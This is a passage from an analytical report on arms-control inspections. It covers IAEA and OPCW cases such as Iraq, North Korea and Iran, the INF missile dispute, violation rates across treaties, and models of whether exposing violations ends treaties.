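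A lack of money can also limit routine visits. According to the letter that Erath reproduces, the United States had not paid the $17 million it owed for 2026, about a fifth of the OPCW's budget. The organisation's financial advisers warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections from August. The detection probability (*d*) can therefore fall without any change to the treaty's text.

### Iraq and North Korea

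Iraq accepted nuclear safeguards in 1972. IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check reactor fuel, and in practice they checked only material that Iraq had declared. From about 1982 Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre and partly at plants it never declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to take the declared fuel and build a bomb quickly, but the Gulf War stopped it.

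After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. A defector reported that Iraq was using calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines for separating uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. That September another team found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days. Further secrets came out in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

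Within months, the IAEA had exposed a programme it had missed for nine years. The wider access was important, but so were the defector and Iraq's recent defeat in war. The IAEA's earlier failure led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations. By the end of 2022 it was in force for 140 parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the State Department.

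Inspectors were much quicker in North Korea. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its laboratory at Yongbyon and analysed the dust. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so they could date the separation from the ratio of the two. The samples pointed to several separations, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted.

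American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold the waste, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. That April, a year after the agreement took effect, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and told the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal with Washington froze the plutonium programme from 1994. Despite the early detection, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

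The Board found three other states in non-compliance. Libya had hidden nuclear work since the early 1980s, and gave it up in 2003 after American and British intelligence penetrated its supply network. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and inspectors found uranium particles there the next year. Romania's new government disclosed in 1992 that the Ceaușescu regime had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium. South Korea and Egypt later admitted small unreported experiments, but the Board did not declare either in non-compliance. Both cooperated with the investigation, and friendly governments on the Board probably helped them avoid a finding.

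### Iran

Iran breached its safeguards agreement by using nuclear material that it had never declared. It began a secret enrichment programme in 1985, and outsiders learned of its plant at Natanz in 2002, when an exile group named it in public. Failing to declare the unfinished plant was not clearly a violation, because Iran's safeguards rules then required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006, which led to sanctions.

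The second breach came to light after Israel stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018. According to IAEA (2025), inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran had thoroughly cleared a fourth location. The inspectors could enter because Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which it stopped doing in February 2021. The IAEA concluded in 2025 that the three locations had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, which means its inspectors confirmed the violation some 15 years after the work ended.

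On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the United States joined in, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran then suspended cooperation, which is the third breach. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes the situation in June 2026, after further attacks in February and March. Inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant during the period the report covers, though Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location.

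The main worry is 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of it before the attacks, but now cannot say how much is left or where it is. The stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to visit it the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

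Iran blames the attacks for the lack of inspections. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador calling safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat. Iran's fear is reasonable, much like Saddam's fear for his palaces, since anything inspectors learn about the uranium's location could help an attacker. But the fear does not fully explain Iran's conduct. During the period of the June report, inspectors saw none of the ten declared facilities outside Bushehr that had escaped the 2025 attacks. Iran also withheld written reports on its material.

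The Board's rules oblige it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but it held off at five meetings to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3, almost 15 months after its finding of non-compliance. Russia and China, which can veto any new Security Council measures, voted against. By mid-November, the only inspections of the previous quarter had again been at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

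The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had foreseen the veto problem. Any participant could start a 30-day clock, after which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions came back, but they did not restore inspectors' access. Iran then stopped carrying out an agreement on renewed inspections that it had signed that September, according to conference proceedings from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.

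Iran's documented violations are of safeguards, and a forecaster should record them that way. They don't establish that Iran is building a bomb. The State Department judged in its report covering 2022 that Iran was not doing the key work needed to produce one.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The disputed missile, the 9M729, first flew after on-site inspections had ended. American intelligence based its case on flight tests. According to Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, Russia tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land. It then tested the same missile at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that the missile had a banned range and could be launched from a mobile launcher on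 the ground.

Washington raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and made its finding public in 2014. Russia at first denied that the missile existed. After the United States named it in 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was at most 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launch canister to journalists and foreign officers. The United States stayed away because nobody can measure a missile's range by looking at its canister. The American case has grown stronger since Ukrainian officials reported in 2025 that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine, once over more than 1,200 kilometres.

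Russia made three counter-charges, objecting to the target missiles that the United States used in missile-defence tests, to its armed drones, and to the launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania, which Russia thought could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The last charge was the most serious. The United States replied that the base lacked the necessary equipment. But in August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, it fired a Tomahawk on land from a launcher of the same family. The test showed that a launcher of this kind could fire the missile, but didn't prove that the launchers in Romania could. A visit might have settled the question, and in 2022 the United States offered to discuss letting Russia check the base.

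In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Both sides suspended the treaty in February 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. If inspections had continued under the old procedures, they might have turned up something odd and made the programme riskier, but they probably would not have proved that Russia was violating the treaty.

### How the inspections failed

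The table sorts the cases by their main failure, though several fit more than one heading.

| Main failure | Case | First found by |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site or material | Iraq to 1991; both hidden Iranian programmes; Libya's nuclear work; Syria's reactor | Intelligence, including a defector and an exile group |
| Undeclared site or material | Romania's plutonium; Libya's chemical shells | New governments |
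| Undeclared site or material | Syria's chemical stocks | Inspectors |
| Activity outside the inspectors' remit | Novichok poisonings; chemical use in Ukraine | Victims |
| Expired inspection rights | 9M729 missile | Intelligence |
| Refusal of access | North Korea | Inspectors |
| Refusal of access | Iran since 2025 | Nobody needed to find it |
| Discovery without an effective response | Syria's chemical attacks | Victims |
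| Discovery without an effective response | Late destruction of stockpiles | Nobody needed to find it |

Libya, like Syria, hid chemical weapons after joining the CWC, but on a smaller scale. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined in 2004 and hid chemical shells and part of its mustard gas, which its successors declared in 2011.

Leaving out the two open breaches, there are 13 cases. Intelligence agencies found six first, victims three, inspectors two and new governments two. Inspectors would be expected to find few cases if states avoid cheating in front of them. No state in the table is known to have secretly made or diverted a bomb's worth of nuclear material at a site under regular inspection, which is consistent with inspections deterring cheating there. Iran made its 60 per cent enriched uranium openly, at declared plants where inspectors could measure it. Inspectors also found evidence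 to support existing suspicions. Other governments could assess the uranium particles from Iran and Syria without having to trust Israeli or American intelligence.

Inspectors can also clear a state. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive laced with radioactive material. Ukraine invited the IAEA to the three sites in question, and within two weeks inspectors reported no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Russia also accused Ukraine that year over its biological laboratories, and no institution has been able to settle that charge. Access therefore raises *d* and lowers the false-accusation rate (*f*).

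Inspections seem to speed up confirmation somewhat. Inspectors have confirmed, or governments have admitted, eight hidden programmes or stocks under the CWC and the NPT. The time from the start of the breach to confirmation was 9 years for Iraq, 1 for North Korea, 18 for Iran's first programme, 22 and 7 for Libya, 7 for Romania, and 10 and 13 for Syria. Eight confirmations over a combined 87 years is a rate of about 9 per cent a year, against 6 per cent for the two confirmed cases under the BWC. With so few cases the difference could be chance, and both figures leave out programmes that are still secret.

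### Violators per party-year

The next table counts party-years in violation. "Documented" covers admissions, findings by the IAEA's Board and cases with strong public evidence. The last column adds accusations by governments, including doubtful ones, and small experiments that the Board did not treat as non-compliance.

| Treaty | State and conduct | Documented | Added by allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
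| CWC | Syria, hidden stocks and attacks, 2013–24 | 11 | – |
| CWC | Libya, hidden shells, 2004–11 | 7 | – |
| CWC | Russia, nerve agents, 2018–20; incomplete declaration and use in Ukraine | 3 | 26 |
| CWC | China and Iran, doubts about declarations and research since 1997 | – | 59 |
| CWC | Myanmar, undeclared past programme, since 2015 | – | 11 |
| CWC | Sudan, use since 2024; Ukraine, use since 2022 | – | 6 |
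| NPT | Iraq, 1982–91; mistaken US charge, 2002–03 | 9 | 1 |
| NPT | North Korea, 1992–2003 | 11 | – |
| NPT | Iran, 1985–2003 and since 2019; the years between | 25 | 16 |
| NPT | Libya, 1981–2003 | 22 | – |
| NPT | Romania, 1985–92 | 7 | – |
| NPT | Syria, reactor, 2001–07; refusal to explain it until 2024 | 6 | 17 |
| NPT | South Korea and Egypt, unreported experiments | – | 36 |
| NPT | Ukraine, "dirty bomb" charge, 2022 | – | 1 |

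The CWC has 193 members and roughly 5,200 party-years. The right denominator for the NPT is the 186 states that joined without nuclear weapons, which have roughly 8,700 party-years. A few of these states have never brought a safeguards agreement into force, but they have little or no nuclear industry.

| | BWC | CWC | NPT safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented violators | 2 (1.1%) | 3 (1.6%) | 6 (3.2%) |
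| Including alleged violators | 10 (5.3%) | 8 (4.1%) | 9 (4.8%) |
| Documented share of party-years | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Share including allegations | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Nuclear safeguards have about twice as many documented violations per party-year as the BWC, and the CWC has the same rate as the BWC. Including allegations reverses the order, and the BWC then appears to have the highest rate. Allegations roughly double the rate for safeguards but multiply the BWC's by seven, probably because the IAEA can often confirm or dismiss a charge. The CWC's rate rises nearly as much as the BWC's, and most of the allegations concern undeclared work that only a challenge inspection could check.

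These figures depend on some debatable classifications. Treating South Korea and Egypt as documented violators, which their admissions would justify, would raise the lower NPT figure from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. Moving Russia's nerve agents to the alleged column would reduce the corresponding CWC figure from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent.

The INF Treaty needs a separate count because it had only two sides. They accumulated 26 party-years while inspections lasted, with no known serious violation, and about 36 afterwards. Russia was in alleged violation for 11 of those 36, or 31 per cent. Those 11 party-years belong in the remotely monitored class because inspections had ended. The CWC's entire history contains only 21 documented party-years of violation, so counting the 11 as inspected would noticeably distort the inspected record.

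## Comparing violation rates with other causes held constant

The documented violation rates for the BWC, the CWC and nuclear safeguards under the NPT are observed rates (*q*), so a fair comparison must correct for missed violations and false accusations.

The correction needs a detection probability (*d*), here the share of violating party-years that have come to light by now. Nobody has measured it, so the ranges in the table are judgements. For the BWC, the upper value of 0.5 reflects the treaty's first decade, when accusers had named one of the two violators now known. The lower value of 0.2 allows for programmes that are still secret. The inspected treaties have higher ranges because violations seem to have been confirmed somewhat faster under them.

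The counts set the limits for the false-accusation rate (*f*). It is zero if every undocumented accusation is true, and if all are false it is about 2.5 per cent of compliant party-years for the BWC, 2.0 per cent for the CWC and 0.8 per cent for the NPT. In each row, the lowest true rate (*v*) uses the highest *d* and the highest *f*, and the highest *v* uses the lowest *d* and an *f* of zero.

| Agreement | Party-years | Documented | With allegations | *d* | *f* | Corrected *v* |
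|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | 7,000 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.2–0.5 | 0–2.5% | 0.8–15% |
| CWC | 5,200 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.4–0.8 | 0–2.0% | 0.5–6% |
| NPT safeguards | 8,700 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.5–0.9 | 0–0.8% | 1.0–3.5% |
| INF, with inspections | 26 | 0% | 0% | 0.5–0.9 | 0% | 0–22% |
| INF, after inspections | 36 | 0% | 31% | 0.5–0.9 | 0–31% | 0–61% |

The INF Treaty has a clean record under inspection, but the range for those years is wide because they cover only 26 party-years. Even if outsiders recorded violations in 11 per cent of party-years on average, they would record none in 26 party-years about one time in twenty. If outsiders detect half of all violations (*d* = 0.5), that corresponds to a true rate of 22 per cent. The range for the later years depends entirely on one missile.

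The same true rate, anywhere between 1.0 and 3.5 per cent, would fit every row. The BWC's true rate could be a quarter of the NPT's or 14 times as high. The two treaties' ranges still overlap without the disputed accusations, at 0.8 to 2.1 per cent for the BWC and 1.0 to 1.8 per cent for the NPT.

The difference in violation rates could also be due to chance. The BWC has two documented violators and the NPT has six, out of almost equal memberships. If both treaties had the same underlying rate, eight violators would split at least this unevenly 29 per cent of the time. More cases would reduce this problem, but the treaties would still differ in technology, in the incentive to cheat and in who joined. A better test would vary only the means of verification.

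### Two rules for the same tankers

Oil tankers provide the nearest thing to such a test. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others, and pump the oily water overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left in the tanks at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers were dumping a million tons or more a year. MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, has two sets of rules against these discharges.

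| | Discharge limits | Equipment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast; at most 60 litres per mile elsewhere; at most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per ballast voyage | Separate ballast tanks, washing with crude oil instead of seawater, or both, depending on the ship's age |
| Cost to the owner | Careful procedures could save $17,000 a voyage in oil | Separate tanks cost $5 million a ship, plus $1,500 a voyage |
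| Means of checking | Air and naval patrols; a look at the tanks in the loading port | Inspection in any port and during construction |
| Sanction | Prosecution, in some cases only by the state where the ship is registered | Prosecution, or detention of the ship |

The discharge limit of 1/15,000 of capacity was less than seven tons for an average tanker, so the captain had to keep more than 98 per cent of the residue on board.

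Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences between countries or decades cannot easily explain the result. Cost cannot explain it either, because the industry had supported the discharge limits as the cheaper solution, while most shipping states had objected to the equipment rule.

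Captains broke the 1/15,000 limit even though following it could save $17,000 a voyage. The oil often belonged to somebody else, so an independent tanker owner may have gained little from the extra work. Mitchell notes that oil companies, which owned the cargo, liked the limit because it forced independent owners to conserve oil they would otherwise have dumped.

Mitchell argues that the equipment rule succeeded because violations were easier to see, sanctions were strong and credible, governments could build on systems they already had, and the rule prevented violations instead of merely deterring them. In another article, Mitchell (1994) emphasizes prevention, writing that the regulations coerced compliance "by preventing most violations".

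It is hard to say how much of the success was due to visibility, because all four features came with the same rule. Inspectors could also detect some illegal discharges in port, since a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly exceeded the 1/15,000 limit. But the oil-exporting country had to inspect the tanks, and a court then had to act. Missing equipment remains a violation until the owner installs it, so inspectors at every port on the route have another chance to notice it and can hold the ship until the problem is fixed.

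A difference in the number of opportunities to cheat could produce a large gap in violation rates even if both kinds of violation were equally visible. Suppose a tanker makes ten ballast voyages a year for 20 years. The captain has 200 chances to dump oil illegally, while the owner has essentially one chance to leave out the required equipment, when ordering the ship. If each chance has a 1 in 50 probability of leading to a violation, the probability of at least one violation over the ship's life is 98 per cent for the discharge limit and 2 per cent for the equipment rule. The study is therefore good evidence that a rule's design can greatly change compliance, but its result is an upper limit on the effect of visibility alone.

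It also provides little evidence about secret weapons programmes, because tankers must enter ports to earn money, whereas a government can hide a laboratory from inspectors for years. Mitchell likewise warns in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that comparisons between agreements require careful attention to the problems each agreement addresses.

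### Enforcement and transparency

A much broader comparison found no benefit from transparency. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) collected 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. For other treaties, including those on security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that might make them more effective.

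Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. It reports that complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms were not associated with greater effectiveness. This fits the deterrence condition, because a government that expects no response to a violation has little reason to fear discovery.

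The synthesis measures treaties' effects rather than violations, so it doesn't show that inspections fail to reduce cheating. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists economic growth, health and trade flows among the outcomes. A health treaty may not improve anyone's health even if every party complies, and a weapons ban can restrain most of its members even if a few cheat.

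The pooling method also hides the size of the effects. To compare such different outcomes, the researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A fall of ten percentage points with a standard error of five has the same Z-statistic as a fall of one point with a standard error of 0.5, so a forecaster cannot turn an average Z-statistic into a violation rate.

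The result for transparency also combines very different arrangements. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means a committee reading governments' reports, which has little in common with posting monitors at the gate of a missile factory. A selection effect may also make oversight look less useful than it is. Poirier and Hoffman concede that many treaties without a measurable effect may just lack rigorous studies. The finding on enforcement has similar selection problems, so it gives reason to doubt monitoring without consequences but does not measure what inspectors contribute.

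### Members and non-members of the NPT

Statistical work on security treaties has concentrated on the NPT. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces a survey of 13 quantitative studies. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and the other seven had mixed or insignificant results.

Most of these studies could not separate the treaty's effect from the effect of countries choosing whether to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do so in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, given its circumstances, then compared member and non-member country-years that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent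 inside it, which is 83 per cent lower.

The matching matters because screening alone could produce the same gap. If 83 per cent of members had never wanted nuclear weapons and the rest behaved like non-members, the members' rate would be about 1.1 per cent even if the treaty did nothing. Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison accounts for measurable differences between members and non-members, but governments have good reason to hide an interest in nuclear weapons. According to CSIS, an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. A smaller one could still shrink it considerably.

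Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of treaty membership as a whole, which combines a legal promise, access to civilian nuclear technology, pressure from allies and inspections. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that inspections deserve part of the credit because they have revealed hidden activities and given other states grounds for sanctions. It also acknowledges that nobody can observe the programmes that inspections deterred.

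Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, so a study of proliferation counts it as a failure. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, object that this overlooks detection, one of the treaty's main functions. They have a point, since inspectors caught North Korea within a year.

### When one violation encourages another

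Inspections may also reduce cheating indirectly, by reassuring members that others comply. Jeffrey Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* looks for this effect among NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. It counts members as violators in any year they had a nuclear weapons programme. This definition excludes minor safeguards breaches but includes Taiwan, which is missing from the count of safeguards violations. Sixteen states had such programmes in this period, and nine were treaty members at some point while their programmes were running.

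Kaplow measures the treaty's record by the change in the number of violators over three years. With wealth, nuclear technology, conflict, rivals, alliances and type of government held constant, each one-violator increase in this measure nearly doubles the odds that a given member has a weapons programme. For high-risk states, the probability of having a programme is about 25 percentage points higher when the record is slightly worsening than when it is slightly improving. For most other members, the difference is small.

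Part of this link may be automatic, because a state that starts a programme adds itself to the number of violators. But the link remained when Kaplow counted only violators outside a state's own region. This result also makes it less likely that states were merely reacting to a dangerous neighbour. If violations do encourage one another, they will cluster, and forecasts that treat each party's conduct as independent will underestimate the risk of several violations at once.

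The treaty's record had no significant effect when few members allowed full inspections, but the effect could be large once about a quarter of them did. Kaplow argues that states learn little from a clean record if nobody could have found violations. Inspections therefore make both good and bad news more credible. Members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons when the record was improving, and more than 25 points more likely when it was worsening. The average benefit of membership that Fuhrmann and Lupu found may hide these differences.

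Kaplow also finds that members were less likely to have weapons programmes when a larger share of them accepted full safeguards. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing inspections directly, but the effect is implausibly large. The coefficients in the models without an interaction term imply that each additional percentage point of coverage cuts the odds of a programme by 30 to 35 per cent, so ten points would cut them by at least 97 per cent.

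The likely reason is that coverage has the same value for every state in a given year, so the models have only 43 yearly values for it across up to 5,662 country-years. Anything else that changed over those years, such as the end of the Cold War, could explain part of the decline. Kaplow points out that violations may also prompt governments to demand more inspections, much as crime brings more police. This bias probably makes the estimate too low, but nobody knows whether it offsets the effect of other changes over time.

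### How large an effect is defensible

None of these studies isolates the effect of inspections on violations of a security treaty. The tanker study is not about weapons, and the two NPT studies draw on largely the same few countries, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kaplow's data cover thousands of country-years but include only nine violators, so recoding two or three of them could noticeably change the results.

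The studies still suggest rough limits on how much the absence of inspections raises violation rates. Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures imply that violations would be nearly six times as common without the NPT. Six is a sensible upper limit because it attributes the treaty's entire effect to inspections and none to its other features. The lower limit is no effect, which neither the overlapping ranges in the first table nor the synthesis by Hoffman and colleagues can rule out.

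A reasonable central estimate, based on judgement rather than calculation, is that the true violation rate doubles without inspections, with a working range of 1.5 to 3 times. This applies to deliberate violations at places inspectors could have visited, and only if other states would probably have responded to a discovery. If they would not have responded, the multiplier should be close to one.

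## Whether exposing violations ends treaties sooner

A state that discovers a violation can respond by leaving the agreement, and a violator can leave to avoid further inspection. Inspections might therefore reduce cheating but end treaties sooner, because they expose violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

### A model of exit risk

Suppose that a treaty is in violation in any given year with probability *v*, that others discover the violation with probability *d*, and that a discovery leads to an exit with probability *r*. (In the deterrence condition, *r* covered any response, but here it covers only exit.) The yearly exit risk is *v* × *d* × *r*, and the chance of an exit within *T* years is

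1 − (1 − *vdr*)^*T*.

| | Inspected | Uninspected |
|---|---|---|
| Violation in a given year, *v* | 5% | 10% |
| Detection probability, *d* | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Exit after a discovery, *r* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Yearly exit risk | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Exit within 20 years | 21% | 6% |

The uninspected treaty has twice as many violations but is much more likely to survive.

This gap shrinks once the model includes other reasons for leaving. If changes of government or interest add an exit risk of 2 per cent a year to both treaties, the chance of ending within 20 years becomes 48 per cent with inspection and 37 per cent without it. Inspectors expose more real breaches, but they also prevent some false accusations, which can drive states out too. With a false-accusation rate (*f*) of 0.02 under inspection and 0.05 without it, and without the added 2 per cent risk, the chances are 30 per cent with inspection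 and 28 per cent without it.

The result changes again if monitoring deters violations. Suppose *v* is 10 per cent without monitoring and falls linearly as *d* rises, to 9 per cent when *d* is 0.1, 5 per cent when *d* is 0.5 and 1 per cent when *d* is 0.9. With *r* still at 0.3, the 20-year exit risks are 5, 14 and 5 per cent. Treaties with mediocre monitoring would then be the most fragile, because violations would still be fairly common and about half of them would be detected.

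### Exits from the US–Russian treaties

The main treaties on long-range missiles, medium-range missiles and missile defence allow a rough test, because they had inspections in some years but not in others.

| Treaty | Years with inspections | Years without | End | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 0 | 5 | Expired 1977 | Fixed term |
| ABM | 0 | 30 | US withdrawal, 2002 | Freedom to build missile defences |
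| SALT II | 0 | 7 | US dropped the limits, 1986 | Soviet violations |
| INF | 13 | 18 | US withdrawal, 2019 | Russian violation |
| START I | 15 | 0 | Expired 2009 | Fixed term |
| New START | 9 | 3 | Russian suspension, 2023 | Western support for Ukraine |

That makes four exits in about 100 treaty-years, or 4 per cent a year. Alleged violations were the main stated reason for two of the four, SALT II and the INF Treaty, but neither is a clear case of violations ending a treaty. SALT II was never in force and would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway, and American officials also disliked the INF Treaty because it left China free to build the same missiles.

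None of the four exits happened while inspectors were at work. If exits were equally likely in every year, all four would fall in the 63 years without inspections about 16 per cent of the time, so the pattern could be chance. Good relations could also explain it, since most of the inspected years fell between the late 1980s and the early 2010s. The record therefore gives no support to the idea that inspections shorten treaties, though it doesn't show that they protect them either.

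The ABM Treaty is the clearest case of a treaty continuing after a proven breach. It lasted 19 years after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying when the United States withdrew. American officials wanted to develop defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea.

### New START

New START took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two sides extended it by five years, the only extension it allowed. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach for refusing.

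The next month Russia suspended its participation. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Moscow blamed American and NATO support for Ukraine, which it claimed made inspections impossible. The breach was Russia's open refusal of inspections, not a secret missile force that inspectors had exposed. President Putin promised to stay within the treaty's limits, and the Biden administration did the same while taking some countermeasures.

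In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump said the idea sounded good but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later Trump called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", DW (2026) reported.

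His officials put more weight on what the treaty left out. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes a speech the next day by Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who also accused China of nuclear testing. DiNanno complained that New START did not cover Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, and he wanted any new diplomacy to address China's growing arsenal. These objections would have applied even if Russia had allowed every inspection.

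Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

The expiry is poor evidence about verification because the treaty did not provide for a second extension. The suspension is better evidence, but it suggests that a war was the cause.

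### Open Skies and the Iran deal

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. These breaches were as open as the refusal of New START inspections, since Russia had to tell the other members where they could not fly. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) traces American concerns about Russian compliance back to at least 2010. The United States did not leave the treaty until November 2020.

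The Trump administration gave Russia's violations, which had been known for a decade, as its reason for leaving. The government in Washington had changed in that time, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this administration also questioned whether the treaty served American security at all. The violations probably made leaving easier to justify, but they were not enough on their own. Russia followed the United States out in 2021, so one exit can also cause another.

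The Iran nuclear deal fits the model worst. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment and closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. The United States left anyway in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Perkovich argues that Trump left because he was hostile to Barack Obama and believed he could force Iran into a better deal.

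The nuclear archive that Israel stole from Iran gave Trump another argument for leaving the Iran deal, which he already favoured doing. Israel publicised the archive eight days before the American exit, and Trump mentioned it when he announced his decision, which is an argument for discovery as a cause. However, the archive concerned work from before the deal, and Trump had attacked the agreement throughout his 2016 campaign.

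Iran stayed within the nuclear deal's limits for about a year after the United States withdrew, then began to exceed them in 2019. A dataset that records only that the deal had violations and collapsed would make it look as if the violations came first.

A treaty may end after a violation is exposed because the violation and the exit have the same cause. Perkovich suggests that when the military balance shifts against one party, that party becomes more interested in cheating or leaving. Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. Violations and exits would then occur in the same treaties even if exposure had no effect.

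States can also cheat on a treaty instead of leaving it. According to Perkovich, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has withdrawn from them. He thinks states without opposition parties or free media may find cheating less risky than democracies do.

*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a study of what makes arms control last, takes its name from a conflict between permanence and flexibility. Withdrawal clauses let governments respond to new threats, but also reverse what an agreement achieved. If leaving is easy, a government whose interests change has less reason to cheat, so a treaty may have few violations partly because governments withdraw instead.

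### When cheating does not end cooperation

Egel and Vaynman argue, against the common view, that cheating does not show an agreement has failed. They point out that Washington and Moscow negotiated the INF Treaty and START I while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were still unresolved. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many other states to use chemical weapons, and North Korea's departure from the NPT did not lead many others to seek nuclear weapons. A violated agreement can also remain useful. They write that Open Skies flights were critical to the American response to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. Governments can share information from treaty monitoring without exposing their own intelligence sources.

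They count SALT II among the agreements that survived Soviet cheating, but Reagan cited that cheating when he dropped its limits in 1986. They also chose their examples to make a point, so the examples cannot show how often discovering a violation leads a country to leave a treaty.

The violations counted earlier allow a rough estimate of *r* for large treaties. States have violated the BWC, the CWC or their nuclear safeguards in 11 documented cases. In four of them, public confirmation came only under a new government, which had little reason to leave. In the other seven, the government responsible was still in power, and only North Korea left the treaty. That puts *r* at about 14 per cent. Counting Iran's suspension of cooperation in 2025 as an exit would raise it to 29 per cent, though Iran acted after the bombing of its nuclear sites.

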